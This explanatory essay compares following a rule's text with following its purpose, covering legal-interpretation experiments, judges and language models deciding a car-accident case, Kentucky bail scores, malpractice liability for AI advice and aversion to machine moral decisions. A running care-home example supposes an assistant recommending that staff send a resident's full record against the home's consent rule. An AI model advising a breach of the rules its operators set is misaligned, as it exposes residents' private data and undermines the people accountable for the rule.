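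Lon Fuller replied with a harder case, in which local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't exclude it. The rule presumably exists to keep visitors safe, and a truck on a pedestal doesn't endanger them. In Fuller's view, we rely on the rule's purpose even when we keep out an ordinary car, but we don't notice because the words and the purpose lead to the same decision.

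Textualism means reading a rule by its words, and purposivism means reading it by its purpose. The two readings give different answers when an act breaks only the words or only the purpose. If a household bans shoes to keep the floors clean, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the words, while a guest with muddy bare feet obeys them but dirties the floor. In the care home, giving the crew the list of medicines probably breaks only the words, since most residents would want the crew to have it. Sending the whole record would also break the purpose if the resident had asked for the psychiatric notes to stay private. A manager who discussed those notes with a listed daughter in a crowded corridor would break only the purpose.

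Textualists have practical reasons to follow a rule's words. Doing so is quicker than working out the best outcome every time, and it lets people who disagree about right and wrong predict what others will do. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer adds that people who judge each case on its merits make mistakes, so they may do worse overall than people who follow imperfect words. Meehl gave a similar reply to experts who claim to have spotted a broken leg. Purposivists can reply that any written rule will forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones, and that it makes little sense to enforce a rule where it does no good.

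### What people count as a breach

Hart and Fuller relied on their readers' intuitions, which researchers can test. Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, credit Struchiner and colleagues with showing in 2020 that people give more weight to a rule's text than to its purpose. In one of those earlier experiments, 200 volunteers read about four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park, and decided whether someone had violated each one. The estimated chance of a "yes" was 62% when the person had violated only the rule's text and 22% when they had violated only its purpose. In another, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant that had banned dogs because one had annoyed its customers. Of these volunteers, 96% thought that a badly behaved dog in a pig costume broke the rule, but only 48% thought that a guide dog did.

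The advantage of text over purpose depended on what else the researchers asked. In the final experiment, with 364 people, some participants also rated whether the person was morally to blame. They gave text-only breaches an average of 4.58 on a seven-point scale of rule violation, compared with 3.45 for purpose-only breaches. Participants who didn't rate blame gave 3.46 and 3.54, practically no difference. People seem to treat violation as a narrower question about the words when they can record their moral opinion separately, and to mix the two when they can't.

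Engelmann and colleagues had 119 people each judge whether a rule had been violated in 96 short cases, with up to eight seconds per case. Participants found a violation in 65% of cases that breached only the rule's text and 26% of cases that breached only its purpose. They took about 3.0 seconds over the first kind and 2.7 seconds over the second, compared with about 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed. The extra time suggests that people notice the conflict even when they end up following the text.

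### Moral approval and time pressure

People may depart from a rule's text because they defer to what its author wanted. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues tested this in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), which reports six experiments with 2,473 people. In the first, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland read about rules that had either a decent purpose or an evil one. For example, a nuclear power plant admitted only trained personnel to its control room, either to prevent accidents or to hide inhumane research on radiation.

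People gave weight to the purpose of a rule's author only when they approved of it, rather than simply deferring to the author. Students rated breaches of the purpose alone at 3.96 out of 7 when the purpose was decent and 2.30 when it was evil. Breaches of the text alone averaged 4.55 in both cases.

Participants' opinion of the person also affected their ratings. In the second experiment, 168 students considered cases such as a blind customer taking a guide dog into a restaurant that banned dogs. Across four such stories, breaches of only the rule's text averaged 2.60 when the person was otherwise blameless and 4.37 when they had done something wrong that was unrelated to the rule, such as treating the dog cruelly. Some students may have said "violation" only to express disapproval, so the third experiment let people rate blame separately. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, with averages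 of 4.06 and 4.74.

The fourth experiment examined time pressure. Its 359 participants either had to answer within four seconds or had to wait at least 15. This is how often they said that someone had violated the rule:

| What the person breached | Quick answer | Delayed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Text only | 52% | 67% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

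People who had to answer quickly were more willing to depart from the rule's text, both by excusing harmless breaches and by condemning people who had obeyed it. A sixth experiment, with 1,204 people, found the same pattern. But besides having more time, people in the delayed group saw the case again and had to explain their answer in writing, and either of these might have drawn their attention to the wording.

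Real decisions often differ in the same ways. The duty manager has an ambulance crew waiting and may feel at once that the consent rule can't apply. A compliance officer who reviews the disclosure a week later will have the rule on the desk and must give reasons on a form. Based on these results, the officer is more likely than the manager to see a breach, even if they have the same values.

The fifth experiment suggests that people are more willing to look past a rule's wording when its purpose is easy to guess. A ban on shoes might exist to keep the floors clean, which is obvious, or to reduce noise, which is less so. On a four-point scale of violation, acts that broke only the text averaged about 3.3 when the purpose was obscure and 2.6 when it was obvious. Ratings for acts that broke only the purpose rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8, so they were higher than those for text-only breaches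 when the purpose was obvious. Whether the person in the story knew the purpose made no difference. Privacy is an obvious purpose for a consent rule, so the care home's staff may feel confident that they know when an exception is harmless.

### Why the text wins when people have to agree

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran the same kind of test in 15 countries and added a coordination game, with 5,794 participants in all. One example was a zero-tolerance drink-driving law, meant to prevent accidents, that punishes drivers if a breathalyser detects any alcohol. According to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), participants judged a driver who had used mouthwash containing alcohol, which breaks only the law's text, and one who had taken ecstasy, which breaks only its purpose. Participants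 generally gave the text more weight than the purpose, though how much more varied markedly between countries. Legal experts were more textualist than other people because they were more inclined to set their moral opinions aside.

In the game, two players who couldn't communicate had an incentive to reach the same verdict, and this made them follow the text more closely. They may have done so because they expected their partner to follow it. Suppose a player would personally acquit the mouthwash driver but believes 65% of people would convict. Convicting gives the player a 65% chance of matching a random partner, compared with 35% for acquitting. If enough players reason like this, a modest preference for the text becomes a strong one without anyone changing their mind about the driver.

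People can also coordinate on how earlier cases were decided. Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Heintz describe two further experiments in the abstracts of *Law's Many Users* (2025), a University of Tartu conference on legal interpretation. In the first, 176 people played again with a partner whose verdicts they had already matched. Those whose partner had followed the rule's text were more likely to follow it than those whose partner had followed its purpose. In the second, 175 people faced a new rule, and a history of following the text still had an effect, but a history of following the purpose didn't. Staff at a care home that has always made exceptions for ambulance crews might therefore expect one another to keep making them, but not to be as flexible about a new rule on visitors.

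All these participants were judging what somebody else had done, rather than deciding whether to obey a rule themselves. A duty manager who agreed that sharing the list breaks the consent rule, but shared it anyway, would still count as a textualist in these experiments. Judges are more useful for studying obedience, because their verdict on what the law requires also decides what happens to the parties.

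### Federal judges and a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a fictional case about a passenger badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. A court had put her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska had no cap. The judges received legal arguments from both sides and the relevant cases and statutes, and had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

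The researchers varied three things. The first was whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, a test that calls for judgment, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The third was which friend seemed more sympathetic. For instance, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, which has no legal bearing on which state's law applies.

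Judges reached the legally expected result only 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, reanalysed the data, and their figures imply these rates for the eight versions of the case:

| Court | Accident | Expected law | Plaintiff sympathetic | Defendant sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas, with cap | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 100% | 75% |
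| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas, with cap | 18% | 33% |

The average over the eight versions is 61%, so the overall figure of 52% is low partly because more judges happened to get the versions with low rates. Each version had fewer than eight judges on average, so we shouldn't read much into the rate for any single version.

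Averaging by court gives compliance of 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Klerman and Spamann consider this weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, partly because of the sample size and partly because the two courts' tests also differ in content. A judge who believes that the law of the place of the accident should apply will comply in Wyoming and depart from the standard in South Dakota, even if rules have no special force. Judges did favour that law, applying it about 66% of the time.

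The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, when 46% should have on the expected reading. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. The materials described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge may have thought it unjust to cut her award by two-thirds. Posner and Saran distinguish this from sympathy, because someone can believe that an unlikeable victim deserves full compensation.

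Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, but the experiment had so few judges that it could easily have missed an effect. Judges applied the cap about 21 percentage points more often when the defendant was the sympathetic party, and the data are consistent with anything from 9 points less often to 52 points more often.

### When a departure may be lawful

Posner and Saran argue that many of the South Dakota decisions may have been lawful, so the results may not mean that judges ignore the law about half the time. Under the standard, judges should consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to be the right one, which leaves room for exceptions.

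One judge used that room to choose Kansas law for two friends who had lived in Nebraska. The judge noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and that the friends didn't have a special relationship such as marriage. The researchers scored this as an error, but it reads like ordinary discretion. If we treat every South Dakota decision as permissible, the only clear departures from the rule are in Wyoming, where about a quarter of decisions went against it.

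Other departures were probably mistakes, such as an error about where the passenger lived at the time. Some judges may have cited the standard to justify a result they had chosen because they thought it was fair. An outsider can't easily distinguish this from a sincere use of discretion, because the written opinions rarely mention the cap's effect on the passenger.

The consent rule in the care home is more like Wyoming's rule. If the home had instead told staff to share records "only where appropriate", the manager could have sent the list of medicines without disobeying, but so could a manager who was careless about privacy.

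### Judges, students and a war-crimes appeal

An earlier experiment suggested that legal materials bind judges less than lawyers assume. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) had 32 federal judges spend 55 minutes on a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more. According to Posner and Saran, sympathy swayed the judges instead, while law students who later did the same experiment followed the precedent more closely and paid less attention to the defendant.

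This seems to conflict with the finding by Hannikainen and colleagues that legal experts are more textualist than other people. Legal training may teach people to put their moral opinions aside, while years of deciding real cases may teach them when a strict result would be unfair. The tasks were also very different. Sticking to the words is easier in a two-sentence story about mouthwash than in an appeal with a full set of legal briefs, where a determined reader can find support for either side.

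The two experiments with judges also had different results. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions in the war-crimes appeal, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign that it did in the car accident case. In both experiments, the legal materials had less influence than expected.

### The same cases given to language models

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, as the students had done. Posner and Saran tried to prompt it to decide like the professional judges, but failed.

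They then gave the car-accident case to GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. They gave it the same materials as the judges and told it to act as a federal district judge. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, and the model reached the expected result in all 200 runs. Repeated runs are closer to asking one judge the same question over and over than to asking 200 judges. But the result didn't change when the researchers told the model that it was in an experiment and drew its attention to sympathy. The model also doesn't seem to have recognised the case, since it sometimes credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein when they asked where the materials came from.

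Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Reached the expected result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Among the models that departed from the expected law, GPT-4o and the two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. GPT-4.1 instead applied the law of the friends' home state whichever court it was assigned to, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Checking only its South Dakota decisions would not have revealed the error.

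GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can identify the expected result from a long file and isn't swayed by irrelevant facts about the parties. The score is weaker evidence that the model judges well. Under South Dakota's standard, it never used the discretion that Posner and Saran think the law allows, and they ask whether such consistency makes a model better or worse than a human judge. The model did much better than the judges if good judging means treating like cases alike, but it lacks something useful if good judging sometimes means softening a rule that would produce an injustice.

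### Which side the model is on

So far, the care home's assistant has recommended sending the whole record, against the consent rule. A model trained on past requests might well do that if staff had often made exceptions, because it would learn from what they did rather than what the rule required. A general language model learns instead from texts such as textbooks and judges' published opinions. Posner and Saran suggest that these mostly give the official story that judges simply follow the law. They also suspect that developers design these models to give some weight to legal rules. If the care home gave such a model the consent rule and asked about the ambulance crew, it might recommend refusing. The manager would then disagree with both the rule and the model.

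Not every language model reads rules more literally than people do. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that earlier replications of the text-and-purpose experiments found very high correlations between models' verdicts and people's, but that a model's answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people. A model can therefore match the average person and still contradict many individuals. If 65% of people say that breaking a rule's text but not its purpose is a violation, and the model says so every time, it agrees with the majority but disagrees with about a third of its overseers, always in favour of the text.

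We don't know what those overseers would do next, because none of these studies gave people a machine's advice. GPT-5 decided the car-accident case separately, and the judges never saw its answer, which differed from that of about 48% of them. If they had seen it, some might have realised that they had misread where the passenger lived. Others had reasons for their decision that the model's answer wouldn't have addressed, and experienced professionals often discount advice from algorithms anyway. Judges who see a computed risk score when they set bail are closer to that situation, but the score is a forecast rather than an interpretation of the law.

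Their behaviour would also be hard to interpret. A judge who changed to Nebraska law after seeing GPT-5's answer might have deferred to the machine, or might have reread the statute and found that the machine was right. If a duty manager shares the list of medicines after the assistant has recommended refusing, the care home's records will show that the manager overrode the AI, but the manager might also have overruled a colleague who pointed to the same sentence in the rule.

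## Whether blame and official backing decide which source is followed

A manager may care a good deal about what the records show. Suppose again that the assistant recommends sending the resident's whole record, against the consent rule. A manager who refuses the ambulance crew can cite the rule if the resident dies, and one who sends everything can cite the assistant if the family complains. A manager who shares only the list of medicines has gone against both and can cite only personal judgment.

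One view is that overseers think ahead in this way and follow whichever source will protect them if the decision goes wrong, even when they trust another source more. If so, official backing for a recommendation should change decisions even when nobody has learned anything new about the case. Bail decisions in Kentucky can be used to test this prediction.

### How Kentucky turned a score into a default

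After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first post money bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011 to June 2013, court officers scored defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency had built it by fitting a regression to its own records. It was a forecasting formula much like Burgess's, except that some answers added more points than others. A case already pending added 7 points, an earlier conviction for felony escape 3, a missed court date 2, no verified local address 2 and no verified means of support 1. A total of 0–5 meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, 6–13 a moderate risk and 14–24 a high risk.

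A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and no verified address (2) scored 13, which was moderate risk. If the officer also couldn't verify a means of support, the score was 14, which was high risk. The officer then phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes.

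In June 2011, a new state law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but set no default for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default by giving a reason, which could be a couple of words, such as "flight risk". The Intercept (2020) reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them. So the default had legal backing but was much weaker than the care home's consent rule.

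The scores ranked defendants by risk, but somebody had to decide how much risk was acceptable and therefore where the default should apply. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. The economist Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a default matching this practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the limit at 14 because it wanted more people released.

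### Why release rose so little

Most Kentucky judges did not follow the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In *Roadblock to Reform*, a report for the American Constitution Society, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants from 63% to 100%. It rose to 67%. The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time, releasing only 37% of these defendants without money bail. According to The Intercept, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016.

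Stevenson and Doleac think judges' fear of losing their jobs helps explain this. Twenty-nine US states elect their trial judges, and a judge who seems "soft on crime" may lose the next election. Virginia has a similar problem. Its risk score recommends alternatives to prison for some offenders, but the median judge diverts only about 40% of them. Nearly all state judges face re-election or reappointment, so evidence from these two states can't show what judges with secure jobs would do. The federal judges who decided the fictional car-accident case had secure jobs and nothing at stake, yet they still often departed from the law they were expected to apply, so people can resist an instruction even when their careers aren't at risk.

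A judge who fears blame has a reason to be harsh, because the public sees only one kind of mistake. Everyone can see that the judge was wrong if a released defendant commits a crime, but when a harmless defendant stays in jail because he or she can't pay bail, nobody finds out that the defendant would have come back to court without trouble. Following the default meant releasing more defendants, and so risking the visible mistake more often.

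### Separating the score from the recommendation

Albright examined what the recommendation added to a score already available to judges, and concluded that official backing has more effect than one would infer from the 4-point rise.

Officers calculated the score the same way before and after the law, but the recommendation was new and applied only to scores below 14. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers compare cases that an outside event affected with cases it did not. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions, but the data covered less than three months before the law.

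She first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones. Before the law, 31% of the low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. After the law, their rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group's, an increase of roughly half.

Those two groups are very different, so she also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. Judges could treat a "moderate" label more kindly than a "high" one, and people with 14 points were more likely to have felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

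Even that figure may be too high. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a score they hadn't heard before. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. The ratio, 7.9/9.9, suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If L is the effect of a "moderate" label compared with a "high" one, the effect of the recommendation alone is

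R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

The gap before the law implies that L was at most 8.1 percentage points, so R, the effect of the recommendation, was between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. People who scored 14 points were released without money bail 16% of the time, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions near the cutoff by about 30–40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge could hardly have learned anything new from seeing them labelled low risk, yet these defendants' chance of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

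Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A rise from 31% to about 46% is large compared with where judges started, but it covers only 15 of the 69 percentage points between their old practice and full compliance. Judges still overrode the default in more than half of cases. The 4-point rise that Stevenson and Doleac report is in the share of people who left jail, including those who paid. Someone who would have paid anyway benefits from a lenient decision but doesn't raise the release rate. Albright's data also end in mid-2013, and some of the law's effect faded later.

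### Whether less blame explains the change

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by making mistakes less costly for judges. Her model assumes that judges care only about their reputations, and compares two expected costs:

cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for releasing someone who misbehaves

Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time and a judge loses 1 unit of reputation for each detention, so the average loss from setting bail is 0.5 units. If the judge would lose 4 units through blame for a bad release, they will release anyone whose risk is below 12.5%, because 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. Now suppose the legislature's recommendation to release reduces that loss to 3 units. The limit rises to about 16.7%, so the judge now releases a defendant with a 15% risk, although the forecast hasn't changed,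 but still sets money bail for one with a 25% risk. A judge who is protecting their reputation can therefore follow the recommendation more often and still override it in many cases.

There are some signs that judges think about blame. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, an event that might make leniency riskier for them. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

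But nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected. Albright infers the mechanism from decisions changing when the forecasts didn't, which rules out only the idea that recommendations work purely by passing on forecasts. A judge might instead follow the default out of respect for the legislature, to avoid having to give a reason on the phone, or because they take it as a sign that moderate-risk defendants are safer than they sound. Each of these would make lenient decisions more common in the same cases. To separate these explanations from blame, researchers would need to change who takes the blame while keeping the recommendation's wording and the effort of overriding it the same.

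The stronger claim, that overseers follow whatever protects them from blame, also fits any result unless expected blame is measured separately. If a judge follows the default, one can say the legislature's backing gave enough protection, and if the judge overrides it, one can say the backing wasn't enough.

### Overrides by race

In earlier slides on the same law, Albright reported that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The Intercept describes a 2019 study with the same result for moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was Black.

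Kentucky's judges usually decided by phone without seeing the defendant, but names can suggest race, and the forms available to judges at the time also listed it.

Fear of blame could explain this pattern if judges expected more criticism for releasing a Black defendant who went on to commit a crime. Prejudice about who is dangerous could also explain it on its own, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the default applied to everyone below 14 points, but judges could override it so easily that it protected white defendants more reliably than Black defendants.

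### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

Malpractice cases allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask potential jurors whom they would blame. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) argues that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice, what hospitals buy and what developers build. Some legal scholars had worried that doctors would ignore good but unusual AI advice, because courts tend to protect doctors who give standard care.

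Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged doctors' responses to AI advice. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or nonstandard care. The patient was harmed in every case. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they judged the two choices about equally reasonable.

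Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they recruited in 2023 and 2024. The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the question is which dose of chemotherapy to give her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. If we sort the average ratings by the dose the patient received, we can see how much protection each source gave the doctor:

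| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated the doctor's choice 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points higher when the dose was standard, whatever the AI had advised. They seem to have credited the doctor separately for each. The German public gave more credit for standard care. The German physicians rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it.

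The middle two rows come closest in these experiments to a conflict between a rule and judgment, because the AI's recommendation differs from standard care. None of the three groups clearly favoured either. The estimate for the physicians is imprecise and consistent with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for the doctor who followed the AI. Standard care is also less strict than the care home's consent rule, since it is a professional norm that allows exceptions.

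The doctor in the last row went against both standard care and the AI, and received the lowest average rating from every group. Among the German public, however, this doctor's rating was not significantly lower than those of the doctors in the middle rows. Doctors were therefore safest when they agreed with both sources and most exposed when they relied on their own judgment against both. The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses argue over the dose.

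### Radiologists who miss what the AI finds

Rejecting an AI's advice looks worse when people know that the AI was right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two fictional lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

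A correct alert from the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than a miss by the AI helped. The alert raised the share who sided with the patient by nearly 20 percentage points, while the miss lowered it by about six, so a radiologist can't expect much protection from agreeing with an AI that finds nothing.

This could encourage radiologists to follow alerts they don't believe. Suppose nine alerts in ten are false, and a radiologist dismisses all ten. Jurors will judge the radiologist on the one that was real, knowing how it turned out. Ordering another scan after every alert would be safer for the radiologist, even if it wasted time and exposed patients to unnecessary tests. The experiment didn't include a lawsuit over an unnecessary test, so we don't know how jurors would treat one.

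Telling jurors how often an AI's negative results are wrong can reduce the blame they place on the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right, much as participants in the airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues overestimated their model.

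A 2026 study in *Nature Health* by the same research group found that how a radiologist uses the AI also affects whether mock jurors side with the patient. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI has flagged. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury. The jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once.

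The radiologist rejected a correct alert in both versions, and the second reading made no difference to the patient. It may have reduced the blame because it showed that the radiologist had taken care. If so, overseers can reduce the blame they face for rejecting a machine's advice by showing that they considered it seriously.

### Who assigns the blame

These experiments measured what observers think of a doctor, not what doctors do. A doctor who expects jurors to punish any departure from standard care might reject unusual AI advice, even though the jurors in these studies wouldn't have minded the doctor following it. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that doctors don't base their decisions mechanically on legal risk, and that liability may affect them indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers. The Kentucky evidence shows what judges did but not what blame they expected.

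Whether accountability favours the rule, the model or personal judgment seems to depend on who will review the decision and what they will see. Voters see crimes by released defendants, which encourages detention even when both the law and the risk score support release. Jurors see an injured patient and an alert that proved correct, which encourages following the model's alerts. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there. The physicians in the experiment were more lenient than the public in either country and more willing to accept an unusual dose that an AI had recommended.

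Opinions can also change as a technology becomes more familiar. Law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's own judgment, but that jurors may come to see following AI advice as the reasonable choice even when it departs from standard care.

In the care home case, a privacy regulator would probably ask first whether the manager had followed the consent rule. A family whose relative had died while the crew waited for the list of medicines would be more likely to ask why the manager had used the rule as an excuse. The manager can't satisfy both, and may not know in advance which of them will question the decision.

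The home could reduce this uncertainty as Kentucky's legislature tried to, by backing a particular choice in advance. It might promise not to discipline anyone who shares a list of medicines with an ambulance crew and writes down why. If managers then shared the list more often, it would still be unclear whether they had always wanted to but been afraid, or had come to think sharing was right because their employer approved.

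## Whether people accept machine judgment on moral questions

People can eventually check a forecast of how many cars Tesla will deliver, but they may never settle whether a resident's privacy matters more than faster treatment. Even if the ambulance crew save the resident, people can still disagree about whether the manager should have sent the psychiatric notes. Much of the evidence on forecasting depends on people seeing a model's mistakes, and moral advice rarely leads to a mistake that everyone recognises. People might therefore never learn to distrust a machine's moral judgment, or they might reject it from the start.

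There is evidence for both. People say that machines shouldn't make moral decisions, but moral advice from machines changes their minds.

### Machines as decision-makers

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people in the United States and Canada about decisions that could lead to deaths or keep someone in prison. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a machine or a human decision-maker and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. In one story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. In another, a military story, a drone spots a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The machines were fictional, and participants read only short descriptions of them.

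| Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving choices | Not given | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | Not given | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery | Child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Surgery | Child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strike | Success or failure, combined | 1.90 | 3.53 |

Each row comes from a separate study. The last had 485 participants, and the others had about 240 each. The gaps range from about 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. Participants in the last study read about either a successful strike or a failed one. Success made both decision-makers more acceptable, but it didn't significantly change the gap between them. So people weren't objecting only because they expected the machine to choose badly.

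Better performance did persuade many people to accept a machine when they could compare it directly with a doctor. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between the two for the surgery decision. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, and the other 28% chose the doctor despite a failure rate five times as high. This fits Longoni and colleagues' argument that people count automation as a drawback that better performance can outweigh. But when another 409 people each rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no detectable difference to their ratings, even though they had all read that doctors average 75%.

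A success rate, which measures how often the decisions turn out well, also leaves open the moral question of who is entitled to take a 5% risk with a child's life when his parents are away.

### Whether a machine can think and feel

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer's ability to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. They rated its ability to feel at 1.20, compared with 3.70 for the committee. Both ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in acceptability between the supercomputer and the committee.

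The evidence about thinking is stronger than the evidence about feeling. Some of the stories explicitly described the machine as having no compassion and the human as having plenty, which might have produced the result. When the researchers repeated the first drone study without those descriptions, the gap was nearly as large (1.65 for the machine and 2.77 for the officer). But the study where the child recovered also omitted the descriptions, and there only the thinking ratings helped to explain the gap.

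Bigman and Gray also tried giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions. Its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because participants still rated the machine's ability to feel below 2 out of 5, and the researchers suspect that an emotional machine also unsettled people.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

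Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, studied machines as advisers. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. People can recognise this inconsistency as a fault even if they disagree about the right answer, but a user who asks only once won't notice it.

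The researchers kept six of the answers, three on each side. Each participant read one, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", and then judged a trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their adviser and its advice, so the results describe attentive participants.

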